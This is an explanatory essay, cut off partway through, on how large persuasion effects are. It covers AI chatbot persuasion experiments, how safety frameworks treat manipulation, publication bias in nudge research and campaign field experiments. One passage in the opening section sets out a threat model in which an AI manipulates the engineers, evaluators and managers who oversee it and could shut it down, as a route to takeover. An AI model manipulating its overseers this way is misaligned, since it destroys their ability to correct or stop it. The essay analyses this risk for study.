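# How large persuasion and manipulation effects are, and what they imply for AI influence threats

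## What threat models assume and how influence is measured

AI persuasion is the use of AI, chiefly chatbots built on large language models, to change people's opinions or actions by communicating with them. Researchers study it mostly in experiments in which volunteers read text written by a model, or talk with a chatbot, and then state an opinion or decide whether to give money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. But in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for similar influence outside experiments, in the 2026 US midterm elections and in foreign influence operations, and found hardly any sign of it.

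Persuasion, in its general sense, includes both honest argument and trickery. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses "persuasion" only for influence through reasons that people can examine and reject, while *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) also counts deception, relationship-building and hijacking attention. If a chatbot changes someone's opinion with an invented statistic, their questionnaire answers afterwards look the same as if the statistic had been real. Google DeepMind (2026) therefore measures both efficacy (whether a model changes people) and propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics) in its manipulation research.

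### Four threats and the effects they need

The most familiar worry is mass political persuasion, in which a campaign or a foreign state uses chatbots or model-written text to change how a large electorate votes. In a two-candidate race, a candidate who trails by one percentage point needs slightly more than 0.5% of voters to switch sides, because each switch takes a vote from the opponent as well as adding one. That is a tiny effect if the campaign reaches the whole electorate, but if it can get only 5% of voters into a conversation, about one in ten of them must switch and stay switched until election day. The other side can buy the same tools, so the result depends on the difference between the two efforts.

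A company that runs a popular assistant, or an intruder who tampers with it, can easily reach many people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 121 million daily users for the leading chatbot in March 2025. A lasting shift of half a percentage point among that many people would change about 600,000 minds, even if no single conversation had a large effect. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes one route, in which people come to treat chatbots as colleagues or partners and defer to them, while advertisers bid for control over the chatbots' biases. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) gives a reason to take this seriously even if models never become superhuman persuaders. Barnes doubts that short exchanges with an untrusted party can easily change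 people in important ways, but thinks that friends and partners probably influence them a great deal. An assistant has the hours of personal contact that existing persuaders lack. The threat then depends on whether small effects add up over months of use or fade between conversations.

Fraud is different because it can be profitable even when its average effect is tiny. Chen and colleagues paid about $0.05 in computing costs for each chatbot conversation, so a thousand conversations would cost about $50. If one person in that thousand hands over $5,000, the scheme is profitable, even after substantial spending on finding victims and keeping them talking. The effect across the whole group is a tenth of a percentage point, which most experiments would miss. Simon lists related dangers, including recruitment into cults and bad decisions about health.

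In the last threat, an AI manipulates the people who oversee it, such as the engineers who monitor it, the evaluators who test it and the managers who could shut it down. Tadepalli describes the worry that an AI could convince humans to act for it before it can act in the world on its own. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that superhuman manipulation is a key capability in many of the earliest routes to an AI takeover. There may be only a dozen targets, and they deal with the system every day. The effect has to be large, but only on one person and perhaps only once. Suppose the AI has a 2% chance of persuading each of ten overseers, independently of the others. The chance that it persuades at least one is about 18%. If the dangerous step instead requires the consent of two particular people, the chance falls to 0.04%. The effect an AI would need therefore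 depends heavily on how the organisation around it makes decisions, and experiments on the political opinions of survey volunteers provide little evidence about that effect.

Sceptics doubt that AI adds much to any of this. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* also sets out their argument that advertisers, campaigns and governments have long refined persuasion, and that language models may not improve on what they already do. On this view, AI's effect should be measured against existing methods of persuasion rather than against no message at all.

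### How current safety frameworks treat persuasion

AI developers publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would trigger. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the version it announced in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It said that the framework covers a specific definition of severe harm, that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument wholly unconvincing. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe gave a milder reading in Fortune (2025). He thought OpenAI might now handle persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory matter.

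In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to cyber incidents and cyber capabilities, not persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which assessed the Astra model on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version as the one the company was applying.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, again lists harmful manipulation as a risk, one of four it calls systemic. It defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control) but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and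 prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. That preference makes some sense if reach is what limits influence, since tests before release cannot observe reach, but it does little about an assistant that OpenAI itself has biased.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) does contain a threshold for manipulation. A model crosses it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" through repeated exchanges with people in particular high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably add severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google labels this level exploratory too. It recommends protecting such a model against theft as strongly as models that reach its cyber and weapons thresholds, but less strongly than models that could speed up or automate AI research. Google reasons that harm from manipulation would unfold slowly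 and that society has defences against large-scale misuse.

The relevant EU text is the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Its appendix lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that need particular attention, and signatories must work out scenarios for how each identified risk could materialise (ALLAI, 2025). EPD (2025) objected that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation, and too vaguely. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a taskforce of signatories still debating how to identify manipulation scenarios.

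Neither OpenAI nor Google states how large a change in opinion, or in how many people, would count as dangerous.

### From people targeted to people changed

A rough estimate of any campaign's reach can start from one product:

**people changed = people targeted × share exposed × effect given exposure × retention**

Exposure means that a person receives the message or holds the conversation. The effect given exposure is the change among those people, as a share of them. Retention is the fraction of the immediate effect that researchers can still measure later. In an invented example, a persuader targets one million people, 2% of them start a conversation, the conversation wins over 5% of those who have it, and half of that effect lasts, which leaves 500 people persuaded.

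Chen and colleagues studied the first part of this chain, following the political scientist John Zaller, who in 1992 distinguished receiving a message from accepting it. Most experiments on AI measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay everyone to take part. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot conversation on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to take part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them (just under 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Tadepalli adds that study volunteers are also easier to persuade because they read long, dense replies, trust the source by default, and may not hold their views very strongly.

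If a study measured opinions but the threat concerns votes or payments, the product needs another factor, the share of changed opinions that lead to a changed action. If that share is one in five, the estimate falls from 500 people to 100. Errors also multiply, so an analyst who sets each of the four original factors at twice its true value gets sixteen times the true number.

### How experiments isolate an effect

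Chen and colleagues' first experiment used most of the standard methods for measuring influence. They recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for survey participants, and randomly assigned each to one of several groups. Some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, which argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state residents pay. Others watched a video in which a teacher argued for the same policy. A control group watched a video on an unrelated subject. Random assignment should have made the groups similar at the start, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the treatment.

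Measuring persuasion requires a control group because some people would agree with a message without seeing it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes a propaganda experiment in which 43.5% of people who read an article by GPT-3, an older model, agreed with its thesis. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed. Only the difference, 19.1 percentage points, can be attributed to the article.

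Every such difference is an estimate, and its standard error measures how much it would vary if the experiment were repeated. Chen and colleagues measured support on a five-point scale and found that the chatbot raised it by 0.363, with a standard error of 0.027. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side, here from 0.31 to 0.42. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in 95% of repetitions. Researchers call a result statistically significant when the interval excludes zero. The teacher's video had an effect of 0.349, which is not statistically distinguishable from the chatbot's.

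Five weeks later, the chatbot's effect was 0.206, or 57% of the original. Of the 5,198 participants, 3,412 answered the second survey. A follow-up is reliable only if dropping out is unrelated to how the treatment affected people. Chen and colleagues checked whether this was so. Noels and colleagues note that follow-ups of any kind are rare in this field.

Strong studies are also preregistered, meaning that researchers file the outcomes and planned analysis in a public registry before the data come in. This prevents them from picking the most flattering result afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments. Strong studies also measure whether people changed, rather than whether they found a message convincing. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying largely on raters' judgements of persuasiveness when it rated political persuasion a "medium" risk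 in its 2024 assessment of the model o1. Such judgements rarely match actual changes of mind.

### Scale points, percentage points and standardised effects

Studies report effects in different units that are easy to confuse. Many ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and report the average shift, which is measured in scale points. Papers often call these "percentage points", but that term properly means a change in the share of people who hold a view or take an action.

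Simon describes a large British study in which conversations with chatbots moved people by about 10 scale points on average. The number of people who changed sides depends on how many started just short of the midpoint, which the average doesn't show, so a 10-point shift doesn't mean that one person in ten switched. If everyone started at 30, moderately opposed, and ended at 40, nobody would have crossed the midpoint. The average shift would be the same if everyone started at 45 and ended at 55, but the whole population would have switched.

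Chen and colleagues report the effects of the same conversations in both scale points and percentage points. The immediate effect was about 9 points on their five-point scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and the share of people who supported the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later the effects were about 5 scale points and about 5 percentage points, so retention was 57% on the scale and around 40% for the share. Part of the discrepancy is because the scale averages three questions and the share refers to one of them. Still, there is no fixed conversion between the two units, and the chain above requires percentage points to estimate a number of people.

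To compare studies that used different scales, researchers divide the difference between group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. The result is the standardised effect, d. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30, a shift of 10 points is a d of 0.33, and a shift of 1.5 points is a d of 0.05.

All of these are averages. An average shift of 1 scale point could mean that everyone moved by 1, or that 2% of people moved by 50 and the rest stayed put. It is hard to tell these cases apart in an experiment, because no participant both has the conversation and goes without it. The average is usually what matters for political campaigns, but it can be irrelevant for fraud, or for an assistant that pushes a few fragile users towards disaster. Suppose that 5,000 people talk to a chatbot and none of them comes to serious harm. By a standard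 rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size), the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.06%, or about 73,000 people among 121 million daily users. The participants may also be less vulnerable than the people a swindler would target.

### Why published effects run too large

Publication bias is the tendency for significant or striking results to be published more often than null results. It distorts the evidence most when true effects and studies are both small, as is true of much research on influence.

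If a technique has a true d of 0.05 and many research teams each test it on 100 treated people and 100 controls, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.14. An estimate has to lie about two standard errors from zero to be significant, so any significant positive result will be above roughly 0.28, more than five times the true effect. Out of a thousand such teams, around 54 would get a significant positive result by chance, and their estimates would average about 0.34, nearly seven times the true effect. About ten teams would find a significant effect in the wrong direction. If journals publish only the 54 positive results, a reader who averages the literature will conclude that the technique works rather well, even if no team cheated.

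Larger samples reduce this problem. With about 6,300 people in each group, four out of five teams would detect the same effect, and their significant estimates would average about 0.056, close to the true value. Many older studies of influence were much smaller. For those, statisticians try to estimate from the published results what the average would have been if every result had been published. This is called a bias-corrected estimate.

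## Nudges before and after correction for publication bias

A nudge steers people towards one option by changing how a choice is presented, without removing the other options or making them much more expensive. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*, and more than 200 government teams have since applied it to public services. Nudges are a good first test of published effects because researchers have run hundreds of experiments on them, have debated the average effect in unusual detail, and can compare that average with the complete records of two of those government teams.

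Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, sorted nudges into three types. Information nudges tell people something or make it easier to see, such as a letter from an energy company comparing a household's consumption with its neighbours'. Structure nudges rearrange the options, most famously by setting a default, the option that applies if a person does nothing. Assistance nudges help people carry out an intention, for example through reminders or a commitment made in advance. Information nudges are the closest to persuasion because they work through a message, while a default can work even on someone who reads nothing.

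The meta-analysis combined more than 440 effects from over 200 studies with about 2.1 million participants. Mertens and colleagues first reported an average standardised effect of 0.45, which fell to 0.43 after a correction to the data. With the standard deviation of 30 from the earlier example, that is a shift of 13 points on a 0–100 scale. They also found signs of publication bias, which they called moderate. They calculated that the average would fall to 0.31 if the bias was moderate and to 0.08 if it was severe, but kept 0.43 as their main result.

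The definition of a nudge may inflate the average effect. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as something that alters behaviour, so an intervention that changes nothing is strictly not a nudge, as erikgahner.dk's *How effective is nudging? #2* points out. Mertens and colleagues searched mainly for papers containing "nudge" or "choice architecture", and researchers may use those words more readily about interventions that worked. One paper in the data tested a reminder, which had a small effect, and a default, which had none. It used the word "nudge" for reminders but not for the default. This kind of selection can occur even if every study is published.

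In July 2022, *PNAS*, the journal that had published the meta-analysis, printed three letters disputing it. In the best known, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data and got an average effect of 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study that reported several, the average was 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24). These averages reduce the 13-point shift to between 1 and 3 points.

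### How the corrections work

The main corrections rely on patterns that selective publication leaves in the published results. If journals published every study, the results of small studies would scatter widely around the average and those of large studies narrowly, so a plot of effects against standard errors would look like a symmetrical funnel. When small studies with weak or negative results go unpublished, part of the funnel's wide end is missing, and the average effect rises with the standard error.

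Egger's test measures this asymmetry by fitting a line to the plot. In the nudge data the slope is 2.10, so the reported effect rises by 0.21 on average for each 0.1 increase in a study's standard error. If nudges had no effect and only significant positive results were published, the slope would be about 2.3. Maier and colleagues cite a published guideline under which 2.10 counts as severe. But the test cannot identify the cause of the asymmetry, and publication bias is not the only possible one. Researchers who expect a large effect may recruit fewer people, and face-to-face nudges may be both stronger and harder to test on thousands of people.

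Selection models estimate how many results are missing from the published literature. They assume that a study's chance of publication depends on its statistical significance, and sometimes on the direction of its effect, and they estimate how much lower that chance is for disappointing results. Suppose a literature contains 90 significant results that average 0.5 and 10 non-significant ones that average 0.1. The plain average is 0.46. If non-significant results were only a tenth as likely to be published as significant ones, each of the 10 would count as 10 results, and the average would fall to 0.29.

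To estimate that chance, the model compares the numbers of results on either side of the significance threshold. It also assumes a distribution of true effects, usually a normal curve, with as many nudges below the average as above it. The model can over-correct if most nudges have small positive effects, a few have large ones and hardly any backfire. The true distribution then has no left half, but the model counts the missing results as unpublished failures and lowers the average too far.

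Another method, called PET, extends Egger's line to a standard error of zero, which represents an infinitely large study that neither chance nor selection could distort. With a slope of 2.10, the line is 0.29 higher for a study with 100 people in each group (a standard error of about 0.14) than it is at zero. A variant called PEESE uses the square of the standard error, which makes the line nearly flat among large studies. This suits cases in which the effect is real, because most large studies will then be significant and get published anyway. Both versions assume that only selection connects a study's size with its effect. If small studies test stronger interventions, the regression removes a real difference along with the bias.

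Maier and colleagues used robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which combines these methods. It fits models that either fix the average effect at zero or estimate it, and that either assume no publication bias or correct for it with a selection model or a regression. It then averages their estimates, giving more weight to the models that predicted the data better. Many of the intervals start at exactly 0.00 because the average includes the models with an effect of zero. Comparing the models with and without an average effect also gives a Bayes factor. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of zero means the data were ten times as probable under the models with no average effect as under the others.

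Averaging across models makes the result depend less on one analyst's preferred method. It doesn't protect against errors in an assumption that all the models share, such as the normal curve, and it changes little if one model gets nearly all the weight.

### Defaults and information

The correction affected the types of nudge very differently, as the estimates by Maier and colleagues show (95% intervals in brackets):

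| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d | Corrected, most precise estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |

For information nudges the Bayes factor favours a zero average by 34 to 1, and for assistance nudges by 9 to 1. The interval for information nudges has zero width because models with an average of exactly zero received almost all the weight, not because the effect was measured perfectly. For structure nudges the Bayes factor is about 1, so the data are about as probable with an effect as without one, and the interval includes anything from no effect to a substantial one. The same is true of nudges overall, for which the Bayes factor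 is 0.95. When the analysis uses only the most precise estimates, the Bayes factor favours a nonzero overall average by about 3 to 1, which fits poorly with the phrase "no evidence" in the letter's title.

Defaults are the nudges most likely to have a large effect. Mertens and colleagues put their effect size at 0.62 before correction. They also describe a comparison of European countries in which organ donor registration was almost 60 percentage points higher where the law registered people unless they objected. That comparison partly measures the law itself, since people who do nothing count as registered. But an experiment described on erikgahner.dk found that a savings default didn't make low-income tax filers save more.

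In the second *PNAS* letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections on the data. A selection model gave −0.01. Averaging only the studies large enough to detect a plausible effect gave 0.07, and a method that fills in the funnel's missing side with mirror images of published results gave 0.08. These are close to 0.04, but they are not independent measurements because all four estimates use the same studies. Szaszi and colleagues emphasized the variation in effects more than the average. They noted that under severe publication bias, 95% of effects would lie within 1.00 of an average of 0.08, a range that includes both very strong nudges and very harmful ones. They advised against expecting large and consistent effects, except from defaults.

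*Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022), the third letter, used less modelling. In four of six subject areas, the published effects stop abruptly at or just below zero. A few very large results raise the reported average, so 63% of all effects are smaller than it.

### The dispute over the average

Some of those very large results have little to do with each other. In *Meaningless Means #1*, a November 2022 post on the blog Data Colada, the behavioural scientists Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) objected to both the original average and the corrected ones. They looked up the largest and smallest effects among reminders and among nudges about food.

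The largest food effect, 3.08, came from a cafeteria where people ate more on days when it served pasta portions 50% larger than usual without telling anyone. Barbara Rolls, who helped run the experiment, told the blog that "there was no nudging involved." The smallest, −0.24, came from an online experiment in which fewer people chose a vegetarian dish when an imaginary restaurant menu listed those dishes in a separate section. The researchers had expected this, so the meta-analysis could just as well have counted it as a success. Among reminders, the largest effect, 1.18, came from text messages that told teenagers to go to bed. That figure describes only the 20 participants who were non-Hispanic white, and the trial found no significant effect across all 46 participants.

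Joe and colleagues argued that nobody planning a particular menu or reminder would learn anything from an average of such results. They also thought an average of zero was implausible, because harmful nudges would have to cancel out the strong ones. In finance, the correction had produced an effect of zero with no sign of variation, which would mean that default insurance policies don't affect anyone's choice of insurance. They suspected that the corrections don't work. They added that publication bias could also make nudges look weaker than they are, if researchers don't bother to test defaults because everyone knows they are effective.

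*Rejoinder*, published on Bayesian Spectacles in defense of the letter, agrees that good practice would not pool such different interventions, but says the letter used the data as the original meta-analysis supplied them. It defends the average as a guard against flukes. A policymaker who asks about bedtime reminders shouldn't be given an effect of 1.18 based on 20 teenagers, and combining that result with the corrected figures for assistance nudges shrinks it to 0.07. *Rejoinder* also concedes that "No Overall Evidence" would have been a better title for the letter, because the analysis never showed that all nudges fail. It estimates that 21.5% of the effects are larger than 0.3.

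The bedtime result certainly needs shrinking, but the two sides disagree about which other studies are relevant to it, and therefore about how far to shrink it. The average effect across hundreds of very similar interventions is a good first guess at an intervention's effect, but an average across studies of pasta portions and savings letters is a poor one.

### The debate in 2026

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, published in September 2026, attributes the near-zero averages to the assumption that nudge effects follow a normal curve. In the data, 91% of the effects are positive, yet the corrected models imply nearly as many harmful nudges as helpful ones. Given an average of 0.04 and the spread of 0.32 that Bayesian Spectacles reported, a normal curve implies that about one nudge in seven backfires by more than 0.3. Such failures may exist in unpublished studies. But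 the data would look much the same if most nudges had slight positive effects and a minority had strong ones, in which case the correction has gone too far.

The method preferred in the Replication Index post doesn't assume a normal curve and uses only the positive results. It estimates that the average true effect behind them is 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. Because this estimate excludes the failures by design, it is the wrong number for someone deciding whether to try a new nudge, but it makes it hard to believe that nearly all the successes are flukes. The post also explains why d was so large in the pasta result. Everyone who finished the plate had the same score, which made the standard deviation very small. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

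A second reanalysis shows how much the choice of correction can matter. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) applied RoBMA to 144 estimates from 91 field studies of ways to get people to save energy, recycle or drive less without paying them. The average improvement was 0.093 before correction and 0.000 after, with a Bayes factor of 63.5 to 1 in favour of no effect.

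That result is less conclusive than it sounds, because nearly all the weight in the average went to the straight-line regression, PET. When Hardaker and colleagues left out both kinds of regression and used only selection models, the improvement was 0.064 (0.000 to 0.177) and the Bayes factor was 0.78, which does not clearly support either an effect or no effect. They reported that the funnel plot supports the straight line, but acknowledged that part of the adjustment may reflect differences between small and large studies other than publication bias. For the 11 estimates specifically about nudges, the corrected improvement was 0.169 and the evidence was again inconclusive.

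In the same paper, the uncorrected average improvement was smaller in larger studies. It was 0.335 in studies with fewer than 100 people per group, 0.137 in those with 100 to 500, and 0.028 in those with more than 500. An experiment would need at least 40,100 participants to detect an effect of 0.028 reliably. The average improvement was also larger where participants had chosen to take part (0.278) than where they had not (0.040). Some of that gap may come from sample size, but it is still a reason for caution about any experiment on volunteers.

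### The complete record of two government teams

*The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* also recommends using experiments that publication bias cannot affect. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained such experiments from two American "nudge units", one working with federal agencies and the other mostly with city governments, which had kept records of every trial they ran, whatever the result. The researchers selected 126 randomised trials, which tested 241 nudges on more than 23 million people. Most of the nudges were letters, postcards or emails that encouraged people to do things such as paying a bill, getting vaccinated or rejoining a savings plan. For comparison, the researchers used the same rules to select 26 randomised trials from academic journals, which tested 74 nudges on about 505,000 people.

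In the journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points (standard error 2.5), from 26.0% in the control groups. In the government trials, it raised the share by 1.4 points (standard error 0.3), from 17.3%. The government average, which needed no correction for publication bias, is small but clearly above zero.

Converted to d, the scale of the other studies, the 1.4-point effect is far below 0.43. A yes-or-no outcome with a 17.3% rate has a standard deviation of about 0.38, so the effect is a d of about 0.04. Converting through the odds in each trial gives rare behaviours more weight and yields a d of about 0.15.

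DellaVigna and Linos then examined why the two averages differ so much. The typical academic nudge had 484 people in its treatment group, compared with 10,006 for the typical government nudge. With samples that small, half of the academic trials could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. The academic trials also showed signs of selective publication. The strongest result was between 1.96 and 2.96 standard errors from zero, just past the usual threshold for significance, in nine papers, and between 0.96 and 1.96 in only two. The researchers estimated that a trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as one with a significant result.

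The correction used a selection model that combined two normal curves, because a single curve fitted the data badly. It lowered the academic average from 8.7 to 3.9 points, which removes 66% of the 7.3-point gap between the two groups (standard error 26 percentage points). When the model also accounted for the kind of nudge each trial tested, publication bias explained 77% of the gap and the kind of nudge about 20%. For example, more than a quarter of the academic nudges involved personal contact, compared with fewer than 1% of the government ones. Involving academics made no difference, as 24 federal trials with university faculty had an average effect of 1.0 point.

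The share of the gap due to publication bias is less certain than the gap itself. In the working-paper version of *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) said that publication bias could account for the whole gap. In the published article, a regression on precision, similar to Egger's test, still gives that result. But they warn that researchers may choose small samples when they expect large effects, a problem that also affects PET.

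They also simulated how the government results would have looked with academic sample sizes and selective publication. The average effect would have appeared to be 3.35 points instead of 1.40. Smaller samples alone would have left it at 1.39. The inflated published results had also raised experts' expectations. When DellaVigna and Linos asked academics to predict the government average, the median answer was 4.0 points, while practitioners from nudge units predicted 1.95.

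These trials cannot settle how well defaults work, because only one government trial had tested any and the researchers excluded defaults from the analysis. The 1.4-point average is also not typical of the government nudges. The best-fitting model puts 78% of the trials in a group with an average effect of 0.35 points and the rest in a group with an average of 5.1. The 15 nudges that redesigned the choice, for example by asking people to make an active decision, averaged 7.0 points. This set is small and unrepresentative, but its result is consistent with the wide interval for structure nudges in the *PNAS* letter.

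An average from small published studies of influence is therefore hard to trust until someone has checked it against large trials or a complete record. The nudge research doesn't give a standard discount to apply elsewhere, because one correction cut the average by about half and another by about nine-tenths. Nudges did have some effect in the government trials. The more pessimistic results are more relevant to persuasion, because the effect of information nudges, which rely on a message, almost vanished. Even when a nudge works, it may not change anyone's mind. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours.

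## Field experiments on campaign contact and political advertisements

Unlike most nudges, political campaigns openly try to change what people want. In the 2016 US presidential race, campaigns spent billions of dollars on television advertisements, mail and canvassing (visiting voters at home). Researchers have measured the effects of such efforts with field experiments, in which real campaigns contact voters, and survey experiments, in which people watch an advertisement and then say how they intend to vote.

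Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of campaigns' persuasive effect on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

### The average effect of campaign contact

For the 40 earlier studies, Kalla and Broockman accepted only designs that could isolate an effect, mostly randomised trials, and asked other researchers for unpublished work. They used each study's average effect on everyone the campaign targeted, not the effect on subgroups chosen afterwards.

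When campaigns contacted voters in the last two months before a general election, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.55. That is about one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted, or about one in 175 at the upper end of the interval. Publication bias seems to have had little effect on this estimate. Only two of the 29 estimates were statistically significant, and Kalla and Broockman heard of at least five further experiments with null results that nobody had written up.

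The interval is narrow largely because of one mail experiment, which is so much more precise than the others that it gets about 72% of the weight. Without it, the average would be 0.44 points, with an interval from about −0.35 to 1.23. That is still a small effect, but the wider interval gives less reason to be confident that the true effect is zero.

The earlier evidence was weakest on personal contact. Eight studies of phone calls and home visits close to an election had an average effect of −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies, seven of them randomised, with Working America, which canvasses door to door and is an affiliate of the largest US labour federation.

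The researchers began each randomised persuasion trial by inviting voters by mail to a series of online surveys with dozens of questions, so that participants would not connect the surveys with the canvassing. Canvassers then visited these voters and held either a persuasive conversation or a placebo conversation, chosen at random. Both scripts opened in the same way and diverged only after the canvasser had identified the voter. The follow-up surveys went to everyone in either group who had come to the door, so the trials measure the effect of the persuasive conversation on people the canvassers reached. Comparing everyone on the canvassers' lists would have diluted this effect by including people who never answered the door.

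The persuasive conversation was also more adaptive than a leaflet, because canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then compared the candidates' records on that issue.

In the randomised trials that measured effects during the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations (standard error 0.020), or about a quarter of a percentage point in the opposite direction to the one intended. When these trials are combined with the earlier studies, the estimated effect of personal contact is 0.58 percentage points (−0.50 to 1.66). Even at the top of that interval, a campaign that needed 0.5% of the electorate to switch sides would have to talk to 30% of the electorate.

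Poor canvassing is unlikely to explain these results, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. In North Carolina in 2016, it raised turnout by nearly 2 points, 43% more than expected from earlier research on canvassing.

### Early effects and their decay

Campaigns appear to persuade voters when they contact them early and researchers measure the effect immediately. Kalla and Broockman found four field experiments, two of them their own, that measured the effect both immediately and later. In three of the four, the campaign repeated the contact closer to election day. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

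| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Canvassing, Ohio US Senate seat | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not tested |

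The effect of the Texas television advertisements disappeared within a week. The later estimates are imprecise, so an effect of a point or two could have survived in any of the four races. Part of the drop may also reflect first estimates that were too large. These cases stand out because their first results were significant, and significant results from small trials tend to be overestimates, as in the nudge literature. In the Ohio trial, canvassers also talked about the presidential race, where the immediate effect was only about half a point.

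In the last column, the same kind of contact had no detectable effect even when researchers measured it straight away, so forgetting cannot explain the result. Kalla and Broockman argue that an early message tells voters something new or reminds them of something they had not been thinking about. By the autumn, news coverage and the other side's arguments have done the same, and voters have settled on the candidate they were already inclined to support. An experiment that persuades volunteers outside a campaign and questions them a minute later corresponds to the first column.

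### Finding the persuadable voters

Three studies did find significant effects close to a general election. In each, the campaign had worked unusually hard to find people it could persuade, and its opponent was vulnerable in an unusual way.

In Oregon's 2008 US Senate race, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and sent mail only to those who agreed with it. The mail explained that the Republican senator did not consistently share their view, which many of them had not realised, and it raised support for his opponent by 3.9 points (1.2 to 6.6). In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers about the Republican governor's support for an unpopular law on transgender people's use of bathrooms. Black voters seemed to respond well and white voters badly, which the canvassers' organisation had not expected, so it removed many white voters from its lists. In Ohio that year, Working America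 used its early trial to choose which voters to canvass later about the presidential race. Kalla and Broockman warn that all three results could be flukes.

*What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters About Candidates*, a short guide by the same two researchers, reports a much larger benefit from such targeting. Targeting voters based on the early trials, rather than on polls, experience and intuition, gained Working America an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race in one state and 9.3 per 100 in a Senate race in another.

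These are the most impressive numbers in the literature on campaign contact, but they seem to come from only the two contests with positive estimates. The full paper reports four estimates for the retargeted canvassing, covering the presidential and Senate races in Ohio and North Carolina. Two were positive and two slightly negative, and they averaged 0.9 points with a standard error of about 1. Only the Ohio presidential estimate, 2.75 points, was statistically significant. The researchers got these estimates by comparing how opinions changed among voters whom canvassers had reached and voters they had not, rather than by running randomised trials. This comparison is valid only if opinions in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Early trials may well help a campaign find persuadable voters, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

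### How much advertisements differ

Kalla and Broockman had little field evidence on television advertising, where campaigns spend the most money. Survey experiments fill part of that gap, but they ensure that people see the advertisement and usually measure its effect immediately, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of votes won.

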